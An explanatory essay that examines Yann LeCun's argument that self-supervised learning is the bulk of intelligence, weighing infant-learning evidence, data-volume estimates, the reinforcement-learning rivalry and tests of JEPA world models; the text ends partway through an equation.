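# Yann LeCun's thesis that self-supervised learning is the dark matter of intelligence

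## The claim that most knowledge comes from observation

Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for research on deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reported that he left Meta in late 2025 after roughly twelve years as its chief AI scientist. He now chairs his own company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs.

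Since at least 2016, LeCun has argued that humans and animals learn most of what they know by observing the world and predicting it, and comparatively little from explicit teaching or reward. He thinks machines will have to learn in much the same way to become as capable. His argument rests on a distinction between three ways of training a machine.

In supervised learning, people label examples with the right answer, and the training procedure adjusts the machine whenever its answer is wrong. A program that tells planes from cars learns from photographs already marked "plane" or "car". In reinforcement learning (RL), the machine receives a numerical reward instead of the right answers, and finds by trial and error which actions raise it. A program learning an Atari video game tries out moves, and the game's score serves as the reward. Self-supervised learning (SSL) needs no human labels.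 The training procedure hides part of the input, and the machine predicts the hidden part from the rest. For example, engineers can delete every tenth word of a newspaper article and train a network to restore the missing words, which serve as the right answers. Engineers mostly use SSL for pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, and then adapt or "fine-tune" the network to a particular task with a smaller set of labelled examples.

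### From the cake to the dark matter

LeCun gave the thesis its most famous form in 2016 at NIPS, a large machine-learning conference. If intelligence is a cake, he said, "the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning", with supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) records the wording. "Unsupervised" was then the usual word for learning from unlabelled data. LeCun based the proportions on his estimates of how much information the machine has to predict per example, from a few bits for a reward to millions of bits for video.

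LeCun (2017) showed the comparison again in *A Path to AI* and added on a later slide that it was "Not a jab at RL", but many RL researchers still disliked it. A group at DeepMind answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, and Pieter Abbeel of Berkeley showed the picture at NIPS in 2017 along with a technical reply. LeCun had mainly criticised rewards that arrive rarely. Abbeel pointed to Hindsight Experience Replay, which treats whatever the machine achieved as if it had been the goal, so that the machine can also learn from failed attempts. The reply has some force, because it implies that how much a machine learns from rewards depends partly on how cleverly engineers extract them from experience.

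In February 2019 LeCun replaced "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" on the slide. He and Ishan Misra, a research scientist at the same company, explained the choice of word in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning: The dark matter of intelligence* (2021). They wrote that "unsupervised" is "ill-defined and misleading" because it suggests that the machine gets no supervision. In fact, a machine that predicts parts of its own input gets far more feedback than one that learns from labels or rewards.

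The essay's argument comes down to four premises:

1. Generalised knowledge about the world, or common sense, forms the bulk of intelligence in humans and animals.
2. Babies acquire this knowledge largely by observation. Acting on the world and learning by trial and error come "later in life".
3. Human labels cannot cover the world. Nobody can label everything, and for some tasks, such as translating languages with few written resources, too few labelled examples exist.
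4. A machine that learns to predict the hidden parts of raw data can build up such background knowledge and so approximate a form of common sense.

LeCun and Misra call the first premise a working hypothesis and support it with comparisons. A small child who has seen a few drawings of cows can eventually recognise any cow, while a supervised system needs many images and may still fail on a cow lying on a beach. People learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice, but in 2021 systems trained on thousands of hours of human driving still could not drive fully autonomously. LeCun and Misra attribute both differences to people's background knowledge. The comparisons suggest that people bring a lot of knowledge to a new task, but they don't show where people got it, so the argument relies on the second premise alone for that. The fourth premise does not follow from the others. Even if babies learn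 by watching and labels run out, only experiments can show whether a network that fills in gaps acquires anything like common sense.

The essay also claims less than its title suggests. In the text, LeCun and Misra call common sense the dark matter, and they present SSL as "one of the most promising ways" to get at it, a single step with "surely many steps" behind it. The label has been used differently elsewhere. LeCun's 2017 slides applied it to unsupervised learning, and Meta AI (2023) applied it to SSL when announcing a practical guide to the technique. LeCun was more cautious in an interview about the essay on the Lex Fridman Podcast, *Yann LeCun*. He called SSL "our best shot at the moment" and could not say whether it would lead to human-level intelligence or only to that of a cat. Showing that SSL is not most of intelligence would therefore refute the slogan but leave the essay largely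 intact.

### Lions, cheetahs and video frames

SSL had already transformed language processing by 2021 but had done much less for vision. LeCun and Misra explain the difference with a sentence: "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna." To fill the first gap well, a network must have picked up that lions and cheetahs hunt there and that house cats do not. It cannot know which of the two predators the writer had in mind. With text this does no harm, because the network can give a score *s* to every word in its vocabulary, perhaps 100,000 of them, and a final layer called a softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

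p(word *i*) = exp(*sᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*sⱼ*)

Suppose the vocabulary had only three words, and the network scored "lion" at 3, "cheetah" at 2 and "teapot" at −4. The formula gives about 73 percent for the lion, 27 percent for the cheetah and less than a tenth of a percent for the teapot. These probabilities represent the uncertainty between the two cats in a form that training can correct.

With a film of a lion crouching in the grass instead of a sentence, the network has no list of possible next frames to score. LeCun and Misra say that the number of possible frames is infinite. Fridman objected that it is finite, though high-dimensional, and LeCun agreed, but the correction makes little difference, because a grey image of only 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, already allows more than 10^24,000 different pictures. If the network has to make a single prediction anyway, it produces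 a blur close to the average of all the plausible futures. LeCun (2019), in *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*, gave the example of a network trained to predict how stacks of blocks fall, whose pictures were blurry wherever the outcome was uncertain.

One way around the problem is to cut video into small patches and treat them as tokens, the units of text that a language model reads and predicts. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun said this "doesn't work that well" because so many details of the future are absent from the input. He advocates a rival method, so his assessment is not neutral.

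Predicting missing words is a little more complicated than the example suggests. LeCun told Fridman that networks that fill several gaps at once treat the gaps as independent, even though changing the predator should change the prey, since lions attack bigger animals than cheetahs do. A model that generates one token at a time avoids this problem because it generates the word for the prey after the word for the predator.

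### Energy, joint embedding and collapse

LeCun's way out is to ask the machine for less than a probability. An energy-based model takes an observation *x* and a candidate *y* and produces one number, the energy F(*x*, *y*), which is low when the two are compatible and high when they are not. The observation might be a video clip and the candidate a proposed continuation. One can turn energies into probabilities with a formula from statistical physics, in which β is a positive constant:

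P(*y* | *x*) = exp(−βF(*x*, *y*)) / ∫ exp(−βF(*x*, *y′*)) d*y′*

The softmax is the special case in which *y* comes from a finite list, β is 1 and the energy is the negative of the score. For video, nobody can compute the denominator, because it sums over every possible continuation. An energy-based model doesn't need it. LeCun (2021), in *Energy-Based Learning*, requires only that training make the energy of each true pair strictly smaller than the energy of the same *x* with any other *y*. It is easy to lower the energy of true pairs but hard to keep it higher everywhere else.

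For images, LeCun and Misra favour a design called joint embedding. Two copies of the same network turn *x* and *y* into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent them, and the energy is the distance between the two embeddings. Suppose *x* and *y* are photographs of the same car, taken from slightly different spots at different times of day. Training brings their embeddings closer together without requiring the network to reconstruct any pixels.

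A model can succeed at this trivially by giving every image the same embedding. All distances are then zero, so every pair looks compatible, and the embedding contains no information about the image. This failure, called collapse, can also occur in LeCun's later architecture, JEPA, which predicts one embedding from another.

Contrastive methods prevent collapse with counterexamples. Engineers add pairs that do not belong together, such as a car and a dog, and train the network to push their embeddings apart. LeCun and Misra count the masked-word training of language networks as contrastive too, because the damaged text serves as the bad example. The approach takes a great deal of computation with images, because one picture can differ from another in so many ways that no practical set of mismatched pairs covers them all.

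Non-contrastive methods drop the bad pairs and constrain the embeddings instead. SwAV sorts embeddings into clusters and ensures that every cluster has members, which prevents all images from landing in one place. Barlow Twins favours embeddings in which each number matches across the two views of an image and different numbers do not duplicate each other. DeepMind's BYOL uses two networks, and the parameters of one are a moving average of the other's. This works in practice, but LeCun acknowledged in slides from May 2021 that it is "not clear why" BYOL and similar methods do not collapse.

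The essay's evidence for this was SEER, an image network with a billion parameters. Researchers at the company pretrained it with SwAV on a billion random, unlabelled public images from Instagram, then fine-tuned it on the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. Its top prediction was correct for 84.2 percent of test images, which in 2021 beat the best earlier self-supervised systems. With only a tenth of the labels it scored 77.9 percent, and with a hundredth it scored 60.5 percent, according to LeCun's slides from that May.

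The figures for fewer labels matter more to the argument than the record does. Removing nine-tenths of the labels lowered accuracy by about six percentage points, so pretraining on raw images had replaced much of the labelling, though the drop with only one percent of the labels shows that it had not replaced all of it. SEER is weak evidence about common sense, because ImageNet tests whether a system can name what is in a still photograph. SEER never had to predict what happens next, and matching two views of one picture is prediction only in a stretched sense. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) reports that robots commonly use features from pretrained vision networks, but LeCun still describes SSL from video as "much harder than from text".

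### What infants do

The analogy between natural and artificial learning depends on a premise about babies. In his talks, LeCun illustrates it with a chart from the cognitive scientist Emmanuel Dupoux that shows the ages at which infants grasp concepts like object permanence and gravity. According to Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), babies know by about nine months that unsupported objects fall. LeCun told Fridman that they learn this mostly by observation, "because they can hardly act in the world".

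Some of the developmental research fits this well. Dupoux and colleagues cite experiments in which six-month-olds tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but lose this ability for monkey faces by nine months. Between six and twelve months, infants also get better at hearing the sound contrasts of their native language and worse at hearing foreign ones. Nobody labels these faces and sounds or rewards infants for telling them apart, so infants are probably learning the statistics of what they see and hear.

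But the same paper, which LeCun wrote with two co-authors, concedes a good deal to the other side. It argues that no animal begins as a randomly initialised network. Each inherits a nervous system that constrains what it can learn and how fast, and human newborns already turn towards faces and speech. *Lessons from infant learning for unsupervised machine learning* likewise identifies the "guided and constrained" nature of babies' information processing as a crucial factor. If so, part of what babies seem to learn from a few months of observation was present before they began observing.

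LeCun's reply, in the Fridman interview, is that if individuals do not learn their models of the world, then "nature learned them for us using evolution". This preserves the idea that all knowledge comes from some kind of learning, but evolution selects on survival and reproduction rather than predicting hidden parts of an input. Dupoux and colleagues themselves model it as optimising a fitness score, with a whole lifetime counting as one data point. That makes it much closer to reinforcement learning, the cherry in LeCun's cake analogy, than to self-supervised learning, the cake itself.

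The evidence about action counts against passive watching but not against self-supervised prediction, and the word "observation" blurs the two. Newborns "are not passive observers", Dupoux and colleagues write, since they choose where to look and listen, and learning from observation alone makes it hard to tell causes from correlations. LeCun has never wholly denied this. The abstract of his 2016 talk, *Predictive Learning*, says that humans and animals acquire common sense by observing the world and by "acting in it". His 2019 slides say that babies learn with "remarkably little interaction", and his 2021 slides add "(initially)". A baby who drops a spoon to see what happens is acting, but she can learn without any reward, from the difference between what she expected and what she saw. Walking is a harder case for LeCun, because infants develop a mature gait through trial and error, as they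 roll, crawl, stand and wobble, rather than starting out by imitating how adults move.

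## Counting what labels, rewards, text and vision can teach

Trial and error can teach an infant to walk, but LeCun argues that it can't supply most of what people know because each attempt yields too little information. He bases his argument on the number of bits a machine receives from a training sample and the number of bytes that reach a child's brain in four years.

### Bits per sample

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. In his 2019 slides, LeCun gave figures for each layer of the cake: "a few bits for some samples" for RL, 10 to 10,000 bits per sample for supervised learning, and millions for SSL on video. An image label is at the bottom of the supervised range because picking one of 1,000 categories takes log₂(1,000) ≈ 9.97 yes-or-no questions, or "a little less than 10 bits", as LeCun said in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Dark Matter of Intelligence and Self-Supervised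 Learning*.

A short calculation explains why rewards come out so badly. Suppose a network gives the correct next word a probability *p*. If training reveals the correct word, the network receives −log₂ *p* bits. If training reveals only whether the network's own guess was right, it receives on average

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

An untrained network with a vocabulary of 100,000 words guesses the right word with probability *p* = 1/100,000. Telling it the right word gives it 16.6 bits, while telling it only whether its guess was right gives it about 0.0002 bits, because the guess is almost always wrong. At *p* = 1/2, both give exactly one bit. Rewards therefore become informative only once the machine succeeds fairly often, which supports LeCun's plan to do self-supervised pretraining first and RL late.

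LeCun also says that the more one asks a machine to predict, "the larger it can be" (quoted in Synced, 2019). A big network has billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and occasional rewards provide too little information to set them all.

Moving from this count of bits to a conclusion about intelligence requires a premise that LeCun leaves unstated, that more signal means more useful knowledge. This is not true in general. Every frame of television static contains a huge number of bits, but a machine could study static forever without learning anything. A single bit can be valuable if it distinguishes a poisonous mushroom from an edible one. LeCun himself wants machines to ignore unpredictable details in video, which would mean discarding many of the millions of bits in his estimate. The count is an upper limit on what a machine could learn from a sample, and the real amount may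 be far lower.

### Four years of seeing

LeCun uses another count to argue that text is a poor source of knowledge compared with the senses. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, compared a four-year-old with a large language model (LLM), a big network that engineers pretrain to predict the next token of text. The calculation has four steps:

1. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds.
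2. The optic nerves have about 2 million fibres. At 10 bytes per fibre per second, they carry 20 million bytes per second.
3. Multiplying the two gives about 1.15 × 10^15 bytes for the child.
4. The LLM's training text has 10^13 tokens of 2 bytes each, which makes 2 × 10^13 bytes.

The child has received 58 times as much data as the LLM, which LeCun rounds to 50, and passes the LLM's total after about 300 waking hours. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the LLM's training text.

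Eighteen months later, in *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI*, LeCun (2025) lowered the traffic estimate to 1 byte per fibre per second, without giving a reason on the slide. The child's total fell to about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes. The training text had grown to 3 × 10^13 tokens, now at 3 bytes each, or 9 × 10^13 bytes. The table shows how many times more data the child has under each combination of LeCun's assumptions.

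| Rate per optic-nerve fibre | Text as of 2024 (2 × 10^13 bytes) | Text as of 2025 (9 × 10^13 bytes) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes per second | 58 | 13 |
| 1 byte per second | 5.8 | 1.3 |

Large errors in the estimates could reverse the child's lead now that it is 1.3 to 1 rather than 58 to 1. Other estimates of the traffic in the optic nerves run from about 1 to 10 megabits per second, which is below even LeCun's 2025 figure. At 10 megabits, the child's total drops to about 7 × 10^13 bytes, slightly less than the LLM's. At 1 megabit, the LLM has about 12 times as much data as the child. One small child's eyes might still deliver as much data as most of the public text on the internet, which is remarkable but a weaker claim than the 2024 slide made. LeCun has kept his conclusion despite the change in the numbers. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he was still telling an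 audience in Paris that July that watching teaches a child more than online text can teach any chatbot.

Bytes are a doubtful measure in any case. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), Fridman objected that language is already compressed, so a byte of text holds more knowledge than a byte of vision. LeCun answered that language only approximates what people perceive and that the environment is much richer. Both can be right. A baby who stares at a ceiling for an hour takes in 7.2 billion bytes at LeCun's lower rate. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College site, gives a deliberately high estimate of about 105 million words heard by a child in four years. At LeCun's 4.5 bytes per word, that is less than half a billion bytes, or about one-fifteenth of what the baby takes in from an hour of looking at the ceiling.

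LeCun makes the good point in reply that SSL needs redundancy. If no part of a video depended on any other part, a machine could never predict the hidden parts from the visible ones, and there would be nothing to learn. Redundancy therefore makes vision suitable for SSL, but it also makes the number of bytes a poor measure of how much there is to learn, and LeCun's comparison depends on that number.

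People who are blind from birth receive none of the visual data in LeCun's count, yet they learn to speak, reason and find their way around. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that any comparison between people and models should include blind and deafblind people, and that a fair comparison with sighted people would count the images used to train the newest models as well as their text. LeCun can answer that touch, hearing and movement teach much the same facts about objects and space. He told Fridman that most knowledge comes from "observation and interaction with the real world", which doesn't require eyes. This answer would preserve his thesis, but he could no longer use the 10^14 bytes as evidence for it, because he would be conceding that a child can do without all of them.

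Inherited knowledge poses a similar problem for counting bytes. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, which take up less than a gigabyte at two bits each. The optic nerves deliver that much data in about six minutes at LeCun's lower rate, yet genes contribute more to a mind than six minutes of vision does.

LeCun's argument has better support when only words are counted. His 2025 slide puts an LLM's training text at 2 × 10^13 words, roughly 190,000 times the high estimate for the child. Children learn from far less language than LLMs do, so something else must make up the difference. The word count doesn't show whether that is vision, the other senses, action or inheritance.

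### How text came first

LeCun had expected SSL to succeed through video. He told Manyika that he had worked on video prediction for at least ten years because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything". The main success came in language instead, and he was surprised that "a simple form of temporal prediction works so well for text".

Early hints came from Google's Word2vec (2013), which learned useful embeddings of words by predicting which words occur near each other, and from Meta's fastText, which did something similar. Google's BERT (2018) trained a transformer, a network that compares all the parts of its input with one another, to fill in missing words. LLMs went further with an even simpler task, predicting the next token. In March 2024 LeCun wrote on a slide that SSL "has taken over the world". In a post that November, he called LLMs and BERT "smashing demonstrations"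 of self-supervised pretraining, but added that they work only for sequences of discrete symbols such as language and proteins.

This history at least partly confirms two of the four premises in the 2021 essay. People could not label everything in the world, or even enough data to build a general language system. Networks trained by prediction also gained broad background knowledge that they could reuse for tasks nobody had trained them on. LeCun deserves credit for making both points years before most of the industry acted on them.

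The success of LLMs supports self-supervised training more than it supports LeCun's analogy with infants. People wrote the text LLMs learn from and filled it with explanations, worked solutions and answers to questions. A network that predicts the next word of a physics textbook needs no labels, but it still learns from human teaching, whereas a baby works out gravity by watching things fall.

They are also evidence against using bits per sample to predict what works. With a vocabulary of 100,000, a token carries at most 16.6 bits, hardly more than an ImageNet label. Even a page of text contains only thousands of bits, while a short video contains millions. If more bits per sample led to more knowledge, models trained on video should have easily outperformed those trained on text.

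### The case for reward

The main rival to LeCun's view comes from researchers in reinforcement learning. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities serve to maximise the reward of an agent acting in its environment. In their example, a squirrel trying to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, climb, remember where it buried its food and keep other squirrels from finding it. A single goal therefore requires perception, motor skill, memory and some social intelligence. On this view, an agent learns to predict the world because prediction helps it gain reward, and no separate theory of world knowledge is necessary.

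Silver and Sutton (2025) made a more practical case in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, arguing that high-quality human data is running out in fields like mathematics and coding and cannot contain discoveries people have yet to make. They proposed that agents learn from long streams of their own experience, with rewards based on measurable consequences, such as a person's heart rate or exam results, rather than a human judge's opinion of an answer. Their example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 human-made formal proofs and generated a hundred million more through RL.

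Sutton's side also rejects learning in layers. *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Sutton and Khurram Javed, includes the remark "All learning is continual. It's not a special phase." If that is right, LeCun's cake analogy is misleading, since animals never finish a pretraining phase before they begin to act.

LeCun replies that RL needs too much practice. His 2019 slides list a program that needed 18 million frames of Atari, equivalent to 83 hours of play, to reach a level that people reach in 15 minutes. AlphaStar played the equivalent of 200 years of StarCraft, and OpenAI's one-handed Rubik's cube system used 10,000 years of simulation. Simulators can run many games in parallel at high speed, but the real world can't be sped up, and "anything you do in the real world can kill you".

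In 2024 LeCun recommended that researchers abandon reinforcement learning (RL) in favour of model-predictive control. This method uses a world model, which predicts the next state from the present state and an action. The machine simulates sequences of actions with the model and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome. He would keep RL for cases where the prediction fails, as when a cyclist misjudges whether the bike is about to tip over and has to correct the model. He softened the advice when talking to Fridman, saying that he did not hate RL but that people should minimise its use because it needs so many samples.

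The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. *Reward is enough* is about what could produce intelligence in principle and offers no guarantee about the number of trials, which is what LeCun objects to. His objection is strong for a robot or a car, where a failed attempt takes time and may break something. It is much weaker in mathematics and programming, because a wrong proof does no harm and a computer can check thousands of attempts. RL made its return in these two fields, where, as LeCun noted to Manyika, people can design a system to rate its own programs and proofs.

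### What RL adds to a pretrained model

RL returned in the form of RL with verifiable rewards. A pretrained LLM writes out solutions to problems with known answers, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Companies publish little about what they spend on this. xAI's presentation of Grok 4 in July 2025 showed about as much computation for RL as for pretraining. DeepSeek reported that post-training for its V3.2 model, released that December, took more than a tenth of the cost of pretraining. Either share is large for what LeCun called the cherry on the cake. But LeCun has always said that RL is expensive, and its share of the budget doesn't show how much the model learns from it, because much of the computation goes into generating attempts.

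To test whether RL teaches a model new solutions or only makes existing ones more likely, researchers often let the model try each problem many times. Pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, and pass@256 is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 256 attempts. If RL only makes existing solutions more likely, pass@1 should rise while pass@256 stays the same or falls. Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* RL-trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the pretrained "base" models overtook them when both had many. The test has a weakness on AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, because 256 random guesses per problem would solve more than a fifth of the problems on average.

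Nvidia's ProRL study (2025) found contrary evidence after training a 1.5-billion-parameter model with RL for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed at every attempt. Short training runs may therefore have shown only part of what RL can do.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a theoretical reason to expect a limit on what RL can teach: a model that never produces a correct solution never receives a reward, so it has nothing to learn from. The paper argues that the model can get past this limit by practising sub-tasks it already solves sometimes and then combining them. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. If a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30 percent of the time, it will solve the whole problem about six times in a million attempts,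 so 256 attempts will almost certainly fail. If practice on easier problems raises each step to 90 percent, the model will solve the whole problem 35 percent of the time. This could be described as RL creating a new ability or sharpening ten old ones, and the difference is largely one of wording.

In the most detailed experiment, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a four-billion-parameter base model, token by token, with a copy trained with RL on mathematics problems. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent. They then had the base model write solutions, but used the RL model's preferred next token wherever the two models' preferences differed. This changed only about 4 percent of tokens, yet it raised pass@1 to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from RL.

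The RL model usually opened with "Alright", and just forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35 percent of the gain. Later choices mattered more. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the RL model's token with the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement, pass@1 reached only 14.7 percent, so making the base model commit to its top choice was not enough. The hybrid also solved 67.5 percent of the problems at least once in 256 attempts, against 61.4 percent for the RL model, which suggests that RL had removed some useful variety from the model's answers.

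This fits LeCun's picture fairly well, since the pretrained model could write 96 percent of a good solution. But the other 4 percent of a typical hybrid solution is still about 250 tokens, and each one changes everything that follows. A chess amateur would also improve a lot if a grandmaster chose one move in 25, but we wouldn't say the amateur already knew those moves.

Other researchers measured how much of the network has to change. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained a small add-on, with 0.27 to 0.49 percent as many parameters as the base model, to imitate the RL-trained version on just 100 problems. The add-on matched the RL-trained version's accuracy on two mathematics tests in all four pairs of models. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues used RL to train only 13 parameters, 26 bytes in total, and brought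 a model with eight billion parameters to 91 percent on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems.

An update of 208 bits is too small to encode arithmetic, let alone English, so the model must have had nearly everything it needed for GSM8K by the end of pretraining. This is strong evidence for LeCun's proportions, at least on easy problems. But the same experiment also exposes a problem with his way of counting. Morris and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to reach the same performance. A worked solution contains far more bits than a right-or-wrong reward, but many of them describe wording that doesn't affect the answer.

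## Predicting representations: LeCun's architecture and its tests

Machines gained broad knowledge from text by learning to predict the next token. LeCun wanted them to gain similar knowledge from video and use it to plan. He proposed a design in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a 62-page paper he posted on OpenReview, where researchers publish and comment on papers. The paper doesn't describe a finished system. LeCun called it "a position paper expressing my vision", as quoted in DeSegur's *The Eighty-Year Argument*.

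### One decision, six modules

Suppose a household robot has to carry a full cup of tea to a table, and a dog is lying in the way. The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task, so that perception picks out the cup, the floor and the dog rather than the wallpaper. Perception estimates the present state from the camera images. The actor proposes a sequence of movements, perhaps straight across the room, and the world model predicts the states that would follow. The cost module gives each predicted state a number, which is high if the tea spills or the robot treads on the dog. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total cost, and the modules repeat the prediction and scoring until the actor finds a route around the dog. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and replans. Short-term memory stores the states and their costs.

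The cost module has two parts, the intrinsic cost and the critic. Engineers fix the intrinsic cost in advance and training cannot alter it, which is why LeCun bases a claim about safety on it. The critic is a network trained on the records in memory to estimate future intrinsic cost. Because every module is differentiable, the actor can calculate how a small change in a movement would change the cost, instead of finding out by trial and error. This planning is slow, so LeCun proposed that the robot also train a faster network to imitate its plans and handle familiar situations without deliberation.

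LeCun's design is least definite about the hardest tasks. He left open how the configurator would learn to break a long task into subgoals. He also proposed a hierarchy of world models in which the upper levels predict further ahead in less detail, but DeSegur notes that nobody had built such a hierarchy by spring 2026.

### Leaving out the leaves

The world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One encoder turns the context *x* into a representation *sₓ*, another turns the target *y* into *s_y*, and a predictor tries to get from the first to the second with the help of a latent variable *z*, which stands for whatever *x* does not reveal. The energy of the pair is

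F(*x*, *y*) = min over *z* of D(*s_y*, Pred(*sₓ*, *z*))

where D is a distance. Suppose *x* shows a car approaching a fork and *y* shows it afterwards, and let the representation be a single number, −1 for the left branch and 1 for the right. Without *z*, the predictor does best on average by answering 0, a road that doesn't exist, and its squared error is 1 whichever way the car goes. With *z*, it can answer −1 for one value and 1 for the other, so both real outcomes have an energy of 0, while an impossible outcome at 4 still has an energy of 9. Training must keep the information in *z* small. Otherwise the predictor could copy the answer from *z*, and every outcome would look compatible.

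No small *z* could describe how every leaf on the roadside trees flutters, but the encoder, unlike a network that predicts pixels, can omit the leaves. DeSegur notes that a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, of which a planner may need ten or twenty.

Training favours details the network can predict, which are not always the ones that matter. It can favour a blank wall over a cyclist's swerve, which is far more important but harder to predict. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022), Sobal, LeCun and colleagues found that their models coped with background noise that changed at every step but failed when the noise stayed fixed, because a fixed background is the easiest thing in the scene to predict. An example Meta gave for I-JEPA, the version for still images, is also less convincing now. The company attributed the extra fingers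 in generated pictures to the generators' focus on irrelevant detail, but image generators have since largely become able to draw hands correctly without adopting JEPA.

Early JEPAs avoided collapse in the same poorly understood way as BYOL. In November 2025 Randall Balestriero and LeCun introduced LeJEPA, which uses an explicit constraint instead. Across a batch of inputs, the embeddings must follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve equally wide in every direction. A collapsed encoder puts every input at one point, so it receives a large penalty. Testing the distribution directly in hundreds of dimensions is impractical, so the method, SIGReg, projects the embeddings onto many random lines and compares the points on each line with an ordinary bell curve. A theorem of Cramér and Wold guarantees that a distribution is Gaussian if its projections onto all lines match that curve.

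### Vanishing balls and robot arms

Psychologists infer what babies expect from how long the babies stare at impossible events. Garrido, Ballas, Assran and colleagues (2025) adapted this method in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. They tested V-JEPA, which learns by predicting the representations of hidden regions of a video, on pairs of clips in which one clip violated physics, for example because an object vanished behind a screen. They measured surprise as the distance between the representation V-JEPA predicted and the one it then computed from the video. Surprise was higher for the impossible clip in 98 percent of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66 percent on GRASP and 62 percent on InfLevel, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A network that predicted pixels and several multimodal language models scored closer to chance.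 A JEPA trained on a week's worth of video still scored above chance.

This supports LeCun's claim that a machine can learn some physics by watching, with no labels or rewards. How much it can learn is less clear, since V-JEPA's score fell from 98 percent on one benchmark to 62 percent on another. The comparison with language models was also uneven, because they were scored on answers in words and V-JEPA was scored directly on its prediction errors. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes and colleagues, 2025) used more complex scenes, and most models performed at chance while people were nearly perfect.

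A robot also needs to predict what its own movements will do. V-JEPA 2 (2025) first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. The researchers then trained a predictor that takes the robot's actions into account, using only 62 hours of robot data, as i-SCOOP notes. They tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data, using pictures to specify the goals. The arms reached a given position in every trial, grasped a cup in 65 percent of trials and grasped a box in 25 percent. With intermediate goal pictures, the arms moved a cup to a new place in 80 percent of trials and a box in 65 percent. Octo, a robot model that learned by imitating demonstrations, moved the cup in 15 percent and the box in 10 percent.

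The model trained on about 16,000 hours of video for each hour of robot data, which is as close as anyone has come to LeCun's cake in robotics. But a four-year-old can pick up a box after what LeCun counts as 16,000 waking hours, and the model's million hours of video is more than 60 times that. The researchers also had to choose the camera's position by hand, because the model's predictions were sensitive to it.

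Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built something much smaller. LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and learns its encoder and predictor together from pixels, in a few hours on a single graphics processor. It minimises

‖*ẑₜ₊₁* − *zₜ₊₁*‖² + λ · SIGReg(*Z*)

Here *z* is an embedding rather than a latent variable. The first term compares the predicted embedding of the next frame with the real one. The second applies LeJEPA's Gaussian constraint to the whole batch of embeddings *Z*, weighted by λ. This weight is the only setting to tune, whereas PLDM, the nearest earlier system, had six. To plan, LeWorldModel tries random sequences of actions, keeps those whose predicted final embeddings are closest to the embedding of a goal picture, samples new sequences near them and repeats.

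On Push-T, in which an agent pushes a block into a target position, LeWorldModel's success rate was 18 percent higher than PLDM's. It also beat DINO-WM, which uses a vision encoder pretrained on about 124 million images. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube in three dimensions, and both PLDM and DINO-WM did better than LeWorldModel in the simplest environment, which has two rooms. Maes and colleagues suspect that the Gaussian constraint suits such a simple environment poorly, because the model must spread the few variables that describe it over a space with far more dimensions.

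LeWorldModel's headline result was planning up to 48 times faster than DINO-WM, in under a second. DINO-WM predicts representations too but uses about 200 times as many tokens per observation, so the speedup shows the value of compact representations and doesn't compare JEPA with generative models. LeWorldModel is also a poor test of LeCun's thesis about observation, because every training clip came with a record of the actions and there was no earlier phase of passive watching. Maes and colleagues list pretraining on large video collections as future work and acknowledge that the model can plan only a short way ahead.

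### Why the world has to be Gaussian

A model can predict well and still jumble the facts it predicts from, for instance by mixing an object's position with its colour. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that under certain conditions LeJEPA cannot do this. They consider worlds that meet three assumptions:

1. The hidden variables, such as the angles of a robot's joints, are independent of one another.
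2. Their overall distribution stays the same from one view to the next.
3. Each variable changes by a fixed rule plus independent noise.

For the main theorem, they add that the variables are Gaussian and drift according to

*z′* = ρ*z* + √(1 − ρ²) η

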